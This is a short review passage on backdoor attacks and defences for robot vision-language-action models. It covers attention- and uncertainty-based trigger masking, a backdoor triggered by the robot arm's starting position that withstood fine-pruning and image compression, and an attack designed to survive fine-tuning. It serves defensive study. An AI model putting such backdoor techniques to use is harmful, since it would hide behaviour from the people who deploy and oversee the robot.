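Most of the defences clean the camera image while the robot runs. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for image regions that receive abnormal attention, masks them and reconstructs the picture without the trigger. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small region that changes the model's uncertainty, and checks that masking it returns the uncertainty to normal. Both papers report that attacks succeeded much less often and ordinary performance was preserved. But the backdoor remains in the weights, and a false alarm could hide an object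 the robot needs to see.

Neither method has an obvious region to mask if the trigger isn't in the image. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. Its experiments cover five models and five tasks, and neither fine-pruning nor compressing the camera images stopped the attack. Fine-pruning is the only one of these robot defences that changes the weights, so none of them has removed a backdoor from a robot model. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new robot may not remove a backdoor either, because *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive such fine-tuning.
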